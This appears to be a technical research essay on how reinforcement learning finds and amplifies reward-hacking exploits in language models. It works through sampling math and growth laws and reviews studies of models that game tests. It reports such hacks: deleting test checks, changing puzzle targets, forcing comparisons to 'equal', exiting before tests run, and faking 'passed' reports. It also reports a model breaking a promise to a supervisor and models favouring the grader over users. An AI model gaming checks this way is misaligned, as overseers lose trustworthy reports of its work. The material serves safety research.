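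Training changes the probability p that a rollout finds the exploit, so the chance of finding it at least once in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>), with a separate p for each rollout. Some exploration methods add rollouts. Others raise p or stop it from falling, and a few let the learner assemble a long exploit over several attempts instead of in one.

### Temperature and entropy bonuses

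The simplest way to change p is to adjust the sampling temperature T. Sampling at temperature T makes each word's probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T, so a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common. In the five-step exploit from earlier, the policy takes each unusual action with probability 0.1. Suppose that each step has only one alternative action, and that the rollout also contains 300 ordinary words, each with a 0.1% chance of a slip that ruins the program.

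| Temperature | Chance of all five steps | Chance of no slip in 300 words | Chance of a working exploit | Sighting in 59,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 in 100 million | 0.997 | 1 in 100 million | 0.06% |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.74 | 1 in 135,000 | 35% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.39 | 1 in 51,000 | 68% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 4,300 | 0.05 | 1 in 85,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00009 | 1 in 12 million | 0.5% |

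A little extra randomness helps the model find an exploit, but too much introduces errors that break the rest of the program. High temperatures also favour short programs, which have fewer places for an error to occur. At a temperature of 1.5, the model writes a 300-word honest solution without errors 5% of the time, and a 30-word program that overrides the tests without errors 74% of the time.

An entropy bonus works through the reward instead. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits, while one answer at 97% and three at 1% have about 0.24. The bonus adds β times the entropy to the expected reward. For a single decision, the best policy then makes each action's probability proportional to e<sup>r/β</sup>, where r is the action's reward. An action that earns 0.1 less than the best one is 13.5% as likely as the best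 one if β is 0.05, but only about 1/22,000 as likely if β is 0.01. A large enough bonus can therefore stop training from suppressing the first step of an exploit that loses reward when only partly carried out.

The entropy bonus is hard to set for language models because it also rewards nonsense. If one good word earns 1 more reward than each of 50,000 useless words, the policy gives the useless words a combined probability of 0.01% when the bonus weight β is 0.05 and 69% when β is 0.1.

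### Rollouts per prompt

More rollouts raise n directly, but the gain depends on whether a behaviour works on one prompt or on many. Suppose a run divides 59,000 rollouts evenly among 1,000 programming problems, 59 each. If the solution to one problem has a probability of 0.0001 per attempt, it has a 0.6% chance of appearing during the run. An exploit with the same probability that works on every problem has a 99.7% chance, because any of the 59,000 rollouts can contain it.

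Using more rollouts per prompt and proportionally fewer prompts doesn't change the chance of sampling the exploit, but it raises the chance of sampling a solution to each problem that stays in the set. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of finding the solution, a group of 8 rollouts contains it 0.8% of the time, and a group of 64 contains it 6.2%.

### Novelty, stored progress and populations

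On a plateau, the task reward is no higher for a half-finished exploit than for ordinary behaviour. Random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. One neural network has random weights that never change, and a second network trains to predict the first one's output in the situations that the policy visits. The second network's error is large in unfamiliar situations, and the learner receives this error as extra reward. If the first step of an exploit leads somewhere new, the policy is rewarded for taking it. The error shrinks with repeated visits, so the policy must reach the next unfamiliar situation before the current one becomes familiar. When partial attempts reduce the task reward by 0.1, the novelty reward has to exceed 0.1 to make the first step worthwhile.

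Novelty search, developed by Lehman and Stanley, ignores the score, so a valley of low scores can't block it. It evolves a population by selecting the individuals whose behaviour is farthest, on average, from that of their nearest neighbours in the population and in an archive of past behaviours. In a maze where heading straight for the goal leads into dead ends, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for selection by distance to the goal. However, the experimenter has to choose how to describe behaviour, and the search can only find differences that the description captures. For example, if a program is described only by its output, tampering with the test file doesn't count as new behaviour.

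Go-Explore, by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and how it reached them. It picks a situation from the archive, returns to it by restoring a saved copy of the environment or by retracing its steps, explores from there, and adds anything new to the archive. Once it has found a high-scoring route, a second phase trains a policy to follow that route reliably.

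The archive lets each attempt build on earlier progress, which ordinary policy training does not allow. Each step of the five-step exploit succeeds one time in ten, so a learner that starts over every time needs about 100,000 attempts on average. A learner that always resumes from its furthest point needs about 50, and one that picks at random among the situations stored so far needs about 150.

Training a population of policies makes finding an exploit more likely when runs settle early on one behavior. If each run has a one in ten chance of finding an exploit before it settles on something else, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance that at least one finds it. Making a single run 20 times as long may not help, because the probability of trying the exploit can collapse once the policy has settled. Population-based training also replaces the weights of low-scoring runs with copies from high-scoring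 ones. If it compares runs by the flawed reward, an exploit found by one run can spread to the whole population.

| Method | Obstacles it helps with | Does it favour exploits? |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately higher temperature | Low starting probability | Yes, if they are shorter than honest solutions |
| Entropy bonus | Low starting probability; valleys that are shallow relative to β | No |
| More rollouts | Low starting probability; valleys, if a complete exploit appears before training suppresses its parts | Yes, if they work on many prompts |
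| Random network distillation | Plateaus; valleys shallower than the novelty reward | Yes, if they pass through unfamiliar situations |
| Novelty search | Plateaus and valleys | No, but the description of behaviour may hide them |
| Go-Explore | Plateaus and valleys | No |
| Population methods | Low starting probability and early commitment | Yes, if selection uses the flawed reward |

No method in the table helps with an exploit that the policy cannot produce at all.

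### Entropy collapse in language models

Language models rarely need an archive to produce a long, coherent program, because pretraining has made such programs likely. A 30-word exploit would practically never appear if the model picked words at random, but a model trained on a lot of test code may write it once in a few thousand attempts. Most of a language model's exploration comes from this pretrained distribution, which reinforcement learning tends to narrow. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

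Whether training finds an exploit depends partly on sampling. Suppose honest solutions start at 20% of rollouts and an exploit at 0.01%, and both would earn full reward. If honest solutions rise to 90% before the exploit has appeared, all other rollouts shrink from 80% to 10%, and the exploit's probability falls by the same factor of eight. Its chance of appearing in the next 50,000 rollouts is then 46%, compared with more than 99% at the original rate. This calculation ignores the effect of shared weights, which could also raise or lower the exploit's probability.

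*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) describes the same process for rare correct answers. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model using rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer is correct. Zhou argues that rare correct answers vanish before training has sampled them often enough to reinforce them. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the problems at risk, while sharpening it as usual on the rest, improved both its single-attempt accuracy and the number of problems it could solve given many attempts.

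A policy can also settle on one exploit and rarely use others. In the arithmetic environment of Khalifa and colleagues, a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned before reinforcement learning hacked in 85% of attempts at a temperature of 1, and in 96.3% when it always chose the most likely word. Nearly all of its hacks removed the check from the test file. A smaller model, trained by reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle's target number instead. At a temperature of 1, the larger model changed the target in about 0.04% of its hacks, or one rollout in 2,900. If developers locked the test file and resumed training, the model would still change the target about 20 times in 59,000 rollouts at that rate.

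### Can training reach what the base model never samples?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes the base model's existing solutions more likely, adds no new ones, and loses some.

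Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so researchers read the reasoning behind its rare successes. On the hardest solvable problems in a school mathematics set, where accuracy was below 5%, the base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

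Later work disagrees about how robust these crossovers are. Chen Yang reanalysed nine published models and found that only one narrowly passed a proper statistical test for a crossover, and that none passed after correction for multiple comparisons. The maximum answer length also distorted the comparison. At a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or word fragments), the base model ran out of space in 30.6% of attempts, compared with 12.2% and 2.0% for two models trained from it. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, two small models showed statistically supported crossovers, while two models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss.

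Where the crossovers were real, training had very different effects on equally hard problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, one model derived from it solved the first problem 105 times in 128 and never solved the second. Most problems that the base model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts improved, by a median factor of two to seven. But on 2 to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained models got stuck repeating a wrong answer, and these problems accounted for the whole loss at large k. Starting the trained model with up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning did not fix most of these failures.

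Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked for new abilities in 20 released models whose starting models already reasoned at length. A problem counted as new if the trained model solved it and the starting model finished eight attempts without a correct answer. This definition is generous because a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten misses it eight times in a row 43% of the time. Even so, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set, after subtracting those that only the starting model solved. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang resampled or read the answers. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve.

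By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts also raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. The paper attributes the overall decline to losses on other problems that outweigh real gains. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the model received a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond its limit before reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 across three families of base models.

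The sighting formula explains part of the disagreement. A problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, yet training may sample it enough for the model to learn it. "Never sampled" always means never sampled in k attempts, and even 1,024 failures only show, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 0.3%. For an exploit that works on every prompt, a p of 0.3% would mean about 170 sightings in 59,000 rollouts. An exploit can therefore be absent from a large sample of base-model outputs and still be almost certain to appear in training.

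Sampling settings widen the gap. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely words, which together hold about 5% of the probability. In the five-step example, a temperature of 0.6 lowers the probability of each unusual action to 2.5%, and the cut-off then removes it. Sampling with these settings would never produce the exploit, however many attempts were made, but a run that samples at a temperature of 1 without the cut-off would produce all five steps once in 100,000 rollouts.

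The starting model can also determine which behaviour training amplifies. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves this for a simplified model that must choose the right operation at each step. If the starting model picks the correct operation often enough, training makes that choice more likely. If it doesn't, flawed reasoning that sometimes reaches the right answer can earn as much reward on average, and training may settle on that instead.

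### Raising the prior

Developers can raise an exploit's starting probability without meaning to. Khalifa and colleagues accidentally taught models to hack by fine-tuning them on worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They kept only the examples that passed the tests, 15,599 of about 16,000, but this didn't remove the hacks because they passed the tests too. A model that reproduced these examples exactly would hack in 1.2% of rollouts, so 100 rollouts would have a 70% chance of including at least one hack. Several of the fine-tuned models were exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

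Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacks while keeping the amount of data fixed, by replacing honest examples with hacks in sets of exactly 2,000. All three small models began hacking later with 5% contamination than with 10% or 20%. With 5% contamination, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19% and a coding version of the same model at about 40%. Both reached 45 to 52% with higher contamination. Llama3.2-3B reached about 80% in every condition. It had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the original set, even though that set contained more hacks than the 5% set, about 187 among 15,599 examples (1.2%) compared with 100 among 2,000. The concentration of hacks seems to matter more than their number, though the two experiments also differed in how much honest data the model saw.

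Removing the hacks from the original data before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B's hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model's true success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any condition. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning examples had supplied the exploit, because the environment and the training algorithm were the same.

An exploit learned in one environment can raise the probability of a different exploit elsewhere. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on the arithmetic puzzles with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then gave them ordinary programming problems with some tests visible. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models cheated by copying expected answers into their programs, whereas on the puzzles they had rewritten the checker.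 EleutherAI similarly found that fine-tuning GPT-OSS models on some exploits made them more often use others that were left out of the fine-tuning data, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack.

Training data can make a model more likely to try an exploit before reinforcement learning begins, even if the data contains no examples of hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned a pretrained model on synthetic documents that described ways of cheating on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to use them, and afterwards it also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations.

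In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. They wrote roughly 70,000 documents, styled as news articles, research papers and blog posts, that described three exploits. One makes every comparison return "equal", one ends the program before the tests run, and one changes the test report to "passed". Models trained on these documents mentioned the exploits in 25 to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7% for models that weren't.

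Before reinforcement learning, with no hint in the prompt, the models that knew about the exploits hacked at a very low rate, while the corresponding models without the documents never did. Even a low rate can be enough for reinforcement learning to discover an exploit. In all four runs with Olmo models (two sizes, two random seeds each), the models came to use the documented exploits regularly during reinforcement learning, but this happened in none of the four runs with GPT-OSS models. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, every model learned to hack in most settings.

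To get the Olmo models to hack without hints, Golechha and colleagues had to use larger groups of rollouts and raise GRPO's limit on how much one update can increase a word's probability. They also chose programming problems that a strong model solved only about 5% of the time. This made hacking more consistent, presumably because there were few honest solutions to reinforce instead of the exploit.

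The effect of training documents also depends on their content. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a report of preliminary work at Anthropic, found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to hack, without demonstrating it, could either increase or decrease the behaviour. The number of documents that mention an exploit is therefore a poor guide to how likely the model is to use it at the start of reinforcement learning.

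### Deliberate search

A model that reasons about how it will be scored can also change p. In the five-step example, the model had to take each action by chance, independently of the others. Suppose instead that the model reasons about what the tests check in 1% of rollouts, and in 20% of those it works out and completes the exploit. The probability per rollout is then 0.2%, or 200 times the original one in 100,000. None of the intermediate steps needs to earn a reward, because the model takes them as parts of a plan. It can also reject a half-finished exploit in its written reasoning without losing any reward.

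*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case found by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. A search that rewarded each step separately could easily have missed these submissions, because they were useful for the information they returned.

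Their paper also gives the design and full results of the o3 experiment mentioned earlier. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. For each test, they fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style, such as double quotation marks, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that followed only users' preferences would use the style users preferred in both cases. The researchers measured the difference in how often the two copies used the style, in log-odds so that rates near 0 or 100% remain comparable.

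On average across 14 coding tests and three style features, the copies sided with the grader more strongly at later checkpoints. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

The effect was larger in tests that involved honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

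| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most tests, but a model trained to please users still appeared to favour the grader in three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that model, though it could also mean that the method is biased towards the grader. That bias alone wouldn't explain why the gap grew between checkpoints. They also tested whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the increase.

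The method also detected training on exploits. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Højmark and colleagues note that this matches Redwood's judgement that Kimi K2.5 had learned hacking less strongly.

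A first attempt to reproduce the increase on another model failed. In a post of 4 December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in capability and training, so the failure doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks automatically produces reward-seeking.

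Olmo models can still learn particular exploits, as they did in Golechha and colleagues' experiments. For models like these, a forecaster can estimate p separately for each known exploit. The late o3 checkpoint is harder to forecast, because one copy broke the promise in 9% of attempts and the other in 87% after fine-tuning taught them different things about the grader. Neither copy was rewarded for breaking the promise during that fine-tuning.

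## How a rare exploit spreads once it is rewarded

After its first reward, an exploit is still almost as rare as before. How long it takes to become common depends on its starting probability, how much more reward it gets than the alternatives, and how the algorithm updates probabilities from rewards. When there are only two behaviours, a short calculation gives this time for each algorithm.

### Three growth laws

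Suppose a policy answers a prompt either by honest work or by an exploit. The exploit has probability p and earns D more reward than honest work. The average reward is then pD above the honest reward, so the exploit's advantage is (1 − p)D and the advantage of honest work is −pD. The times below count updates at a learning rate of 1, and would be ten times as long at a rate of 0.1.

Under replicator dynamics, the natural-selection equation given earlier, a behaviour's share grows in proportion to the share itself and to its advantage:

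$$\frac{dp}{dt} = D\,p(1-p), \qquad t_{1/2} \approx \frac{\ln(1/p_0)}{D}.$$

Here t<sub>1/2</sub> is the time until the exploit makes up half of the rollouts. Each update multiplies the odds of the exploit by e<sup>D</sup>, or about 1.65 if D is 0.5, so even a very rare exploit reaches half in few updates. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), a theoretical paper on selection processes, notes that this is the algebra of Bayesian updating, with reward in place of evidence. It adds that some softmax policy-gradient methods follow replicator dynamics. These include natural policy gradient but not plain policy gradient.

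Plain softmax training adds a second factor of p, as in the earlier example of a policy with a single preference between two behaviours. If each behaviour has its own preference, the exploit's rises at the rate p(1 − p)D while that of honest work falls equally fast. The gap between them therefore widens twice as quickly as in that example, and p grows twice as fast:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2D\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad t_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{2Dp_0}.$$

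GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every honest rollout earns the same reward and every exploit earns D more, that standard deviation is D√(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it removes D from the equation:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}, \qquad t_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_0}}.$$

For D = 0.5, the three laws give these times:

| Starting probability | Replicator dynamics | Plain softmax | Softmax with division by the standard deviation |
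|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| 1% | 9 | 110 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 18 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 28 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A learning rate of 1 has a different effect in each algorithm, so comparisons down a column are more reliable than comparisons across a row. Making an exploit ten times rarer adds about five updates under replicator dynamics, but multiplies the time by ten under plain softmax training and by about three under the normalised version.

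If designers use a partial penalty to cut the exploit's lead from 0.5 to 0.1, the exploit takes five times as long to spread under the first two laws. Under the third, the penalty doesn't slow it at all, because the division scales any remaining lead back up.

Under plain softmax growth, the exploit spreads slowly at first and then quickly. Starting from 0.1%, it needs about 500 updates to reach 0.2% and about 900 in total to reach 1%, but only about 110 more to reach 50%. A plot of the exploit rate would look almost flat for the first nine tenths of that time, although the same equation governs the whole curve.

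### What finite groups change

These laws assume that every update uses exact averages, as if the policy sampled an unlimited number of rollouts. They also assume a single prompt, a separate preference for each behaviour, a constant lead D, and no limit on the size of an update. Some of these assumptions greatly affect the predictions. For example, if each update could raise the exploit's probability by at most 20% of its current value, the climb from 0.1% to 50% would take at least 34 updates under any of the laws. Without that limit, replicator dynamics needs only 14.

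Assuming unlimited sampling is especially misleading for GRPO. When 0.1% of rollouts contain an exploit, a group of eight includes one less than 1% of the time. In all the other groups the rewards are equal, so the policy learns nothing from them. When a group has exactly one exploit, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, however rare exploits are. With unlimited sampling, its advantage would be about 32.

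For groups of G rollouts, the average effect of an update on the exploit's probability is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sqrt{m(1-m)}\,\right],$$

where m is the share of exploits in a randomly drawn group. While p is far below 1/G, this is close to 2√(G − 1) p², so growth again has two factors of p, as in plain softmax training. From a start of 0.1%, the exploit takes about 190 updates to reach half of rollouts with groups of eight and about 70 with groups of 64, rather than 32. The square-root law therefore applies only to exploits common enough to turn up in most groups.

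These figures describe the average update toward the exploit, and individual runs vary around it. If a run happens to sample the exploit twice in its first few batches, the exploit starts to spread earlier than in a run that samples it later, and the early lead compounds.

### Planted keywords

Prime Intellect tested how the starting rate affects the speed of spread by giving Llama 3.2-1B a hidden reward for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step. The last three columns below show each growth law's predictions when its time scale is set to match the result for "forgotten".

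| Word | Starting rate | Steps to 50% | Replicator | Softmax with division | Plain softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 29 | 88 | 431 |

No single law fits all five words. Replicator dynamics gives the right time for "midnight" but far too short a time for the three rarer words. The normalised law comes closest for those three, while plain softmax training predicts much slower growth than the model showed.

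Prime Intellect describes the relationship as logarithmic above a rate of about 1%, where each doubling saves three to five steps, and as flatter below that. But the relationship seems from the numbers to be steeper at low rates. Going from 0.47% to 1.56%, less than two doublings, saved 26 steps, and the single doubling from "Tuesday" to "copper" saved more than 55. The exception is "copper" and "ocean", which took almost equally long.

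The starting rates of the rare words are also uncertain. All the published rates match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, or five batches. If that is how Prime Intellect measured them, the rate for "Tuesday" is based on one story, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.87%. The words also differ in how easily they fit into a story. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as in "copper-coloured leaves", and rewarding it hardly changed the rest of the text. The model had to write a different kind of story to include "Tuesday". "Iron" became 20 percentage points more common and "seven" 12 points, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Part of the delay for "Tuesday" may be due to this change in the stories rather than the word's rarity.

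Prime Intellect concludes from these runs that hacks have no "rarity floor", and that any pattern with a nonzero probability will eventually grow. This is true in the equations, since all three laws give positive growth for any p above zero. The experiment supports a weaker claim. Even "Tuesday" appeared about once in five batches before training, a rate that would produce 20 appearances in 12,800 rollouts if it stayed constant. A word with a starting rate of one in a million would have only a 1.3% chance of appearing in a run of that length. A word starting at 0.01% would probably appear, but under the normalised law, on the table's time scale, it would need about 350 steps to reach half of the stories. Every finite run therefore has a practical floor, which depends on the number of rollouts as well as the algorithm.

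The post gives one result per condition and doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so differences of a few steps mean little. Repeating the experiment would be cheap, since Prime Intellect says a run costs under a dollar and takes under half an hour. The company has a commercial interest in people doing so, because it sells training services and used the post to launch a programme of free credits for experiments on its platform.

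Prime Intellect also measured how much the hidden reward varied within each group of rollouts. In every run that ended in hacking, this variance peaked within two steps of when "silver", the planted word in most of the experiments, rose above 50% and stayed there. This is expected because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p, the probability of earning the reward, is 0.5. By the time the variance peaks, the exploit already appears in about half of the rollouts, so the peak comes too late to serve as a warning.

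### Competition with the intended task

In most of Prime Intellect's experiments the model also earned a visible reward for following style rules. The total was a weighted average,

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{visible}} + w\,R_{\text{hidden}},$$

where the hidden part was 1 if the text contained the planted word. As noted earlier, "silver" took longer to reach half of the texts when the model could raise the visible score gradually (58 to 77 steps) than when that score was stuck near zero or already perfect (38 to 51). Prime Intellect explains this as competition for a limited learning signal. Each rollout reveals little more than whether it beat its group's average, and when the visible task offers room for improvement, most of that information concerns the task.

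Dividing by the standard deviation can create competition, even though the reward formula alone doesn't, since the word adds w whatever the visible score. Suppose the bonus is worth 0.2 and one text in a group of eight contains the word. If the texts are otherwise equally good, the standard deviation is 0.066 and the word's advantage is 2.65. If their task scores also vary with a standard deviation of 0.12, the total standard deviation rises to about 0.14 and the average advantage falls to about 1.3. Halving the advantage would roughly double the time the word needs to spread, and 77 steps is about twice 38. In an algorithm without the division, the competition would have to come from shared weights or from limits on the total size of an update.

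The variation in task scores also makes the exploit's growth depend again on D, the size of the bonus. Once ordinary differences in quality account for most of the standard deviation, dividing by the standard deviation no longer cancels D, so an exploit with a smaller bonus spreads more slowly.

A repair that makes the task harder can increase hacking, as it did in one of Prime Intellect's runs. The researchers added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which any text with "silver" breaks. So many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible score stopped improving early, and the hidden bonus was then the easiest way to raise the total.

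Instructions in the prompt had mixed effects. Without them, the hack took off at step 64. Telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours brought this forward to step 41, perhaps because the instruction put metals into the context. Permission to "optimize for any scoring patterns" brought it forward to step 51. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the ban again made the hack take off earlier, at step 53 instead of step 66, but the model given permission did not hack within 100 steps.

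Outside such experiments, an exploit usually replaces honest work rather than adding a bonus to it, so its lead D is the share of honest attempts that fail. As the policy improves at the task, D shrinks and the exploit spreads more slowly.

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, built a toy model of how a rewarded exploit spreads. The policy chooses among three behaviours: failing, which earns a reward of 0; honest work, which succeeds on 80% of tasks and so earns 0.8 on average; and an exploit, which always earns 1. Training uses the softmax policy gradient, which changes the policy's preference for each behaviour in proportion to that behaviour's probability times its advantage.

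Early in training, nearly every attempt fails and the average reward is close to zero. The policy's preference for the exploit then rises faster than its preference for honest work only if the exploit is at least 0.8 times as likely as honest work. If honest work starts at 10% and the exploit at 1%, the average reward is 0.09. The push towards honest work is 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.071, and the push towards the exploit is 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.009. Honest work therefore spreads first, even though its reward is lower.

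Honest work only delays the exploit in this model. When nearly all attempts are honest, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the exploit still has an advantage of 0.2. If the exploit makes up 1% of rollouts at that point, it needs about 270 more updates to reach half, compared with about 54 if the other rollouts always failed. Geodesic notes that with exact gradients the policy always ends up with the highest-reward behaviour, so a favourable start protects a run only if the run is short enough.

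Under GRPO, frequent honest success slows the exploit's spread by a similar factor. In a group of eight with one exploit and seven honest attempts, the exploit's advantage is 2.65 if the honest attempts always fail, but averages about 0.42 if they succeed 80% of the time. This is consistent with how Golechha and colleagues chose problems when they wanted models to learn to hack: they used ones that a strong model solved only about 5% of the time.

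### Early luck

Geodesic proves that under the plain softmax rule, if two behaviours share the highest reward and at least one other earns less, the ratio of their probabilities always shifts further towards the one that started out more common. Both have the same advantage, but the gradient multiplies it by the behaviour's probability, so the more common behaviour gets the larger update. An exploit that earns exactly as much as a correct solution can therefore become less likely relative to that solution because it started out rarer. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio would stay constant.

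Sampling can override the starting probabilities. In Geodesic's simulations of two equally rewarded behaviours that began equally likely, the behaviour sampled more often in the first few steps tended to dominate. Larger batches and smaller learning rates narrowed the spread between runs. In the version with honest work and an exploit, some starting points that led to honest work under exact gradients led to the exploit in some sampled runs. A low starting probability therefore makes an early turn to the exploit less likely but doesn't rule it out.

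The same logic applies to reasons for acting, because rewards don't distinguish between reasons that produce the same actions. In another of Geodesic's simulations, two patterns of reasoning do equally well in training, but one leads to bad behaviour in new situations. Whichever pattern is more common at the start takes over. The reward curves looked the same either way, so nobody could have used them to predict how the model would behave elsewhere. Geodesic points to experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned language models to mix such patterns and saw similar behaviour in reinforcement learning. Those mixtures were artificial, and Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't establish that ordinary language model training works this way.

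### Transfer between tasks

A real run trains on many tasks at once, and learning on one can change behaviour on another. Meinke models this in *Physics of RL* to work out when training should favour reward-seeking over habits that earn reward without any thought about the grader. In the model, each rollout either contains reward-seeking reasoning or doesn't, and the policy has a separate success rate for each kind. Each success rate improves with practice, and improves faster when more rollouts are of that kind. Meinke calls this speed of improvement learnability.

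A minimal set of equations with these features, for a single task, is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p(1-p)(a-b), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \alpha\,p\,a(1-a), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \beta\,(1-p)\,b(1-b).$$

p is the share of rollouts with reward-seeking reasoning, a is the success rate of those rollouts, and b is the success rate of the rest. The constant k sets how fast p responds to reward, and α and β are the two learnabilities. The first equation is the replicator law with D replaced by a − b, which changes as the policy learns.

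If reward-seeking is rare, almost all practice goes to the other rollouts, and b catches up with a. Suppose a is 0.5, b starts at 0.1, and k and β are both 1. By the time b reaches a, the odds of reward-seeking have grown by a factor of only 5/3. If β is instead 0.1, the direct skill is learned ten times more slowly, and the factor is (5/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 165. Reward-seeking that began in one rollout in a thousand would then have reached about 14% of rollouts. Reward-seeking can also take over without an initial lead, if it improves fast enough with practice to overtake the direct skill.

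Training on more tasks can have the same effect as making the direct skill slow to learn. Suppose the habit of thinking about the grader transfers, so that training on one task strengthens the habit on every other task a tenth as much as training on that task directly would, while the direct skills don't transfer at all. With 101 tasks, the habit responds 11 times as fast as it would with one, and its odds grow by a factor of (5/3)<sup>11</sup>, or about 275, before the direct skills catch up. If the direct skills transferred too, they would catch up sooner and the factor would be smaller.

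Meinke's fuller model includes transfer of skills as well as of the reward-seeking habit. In this model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win if the training is more varied. For each tenfold drop in its starting probability, the number of tasks needed for it to win is multiplied by about the same factor. Simulations with tasks of varying difficulty and similarity showed the same tendency, provided that reward-seeking raised success on average and transferred no worse than the direct skills.

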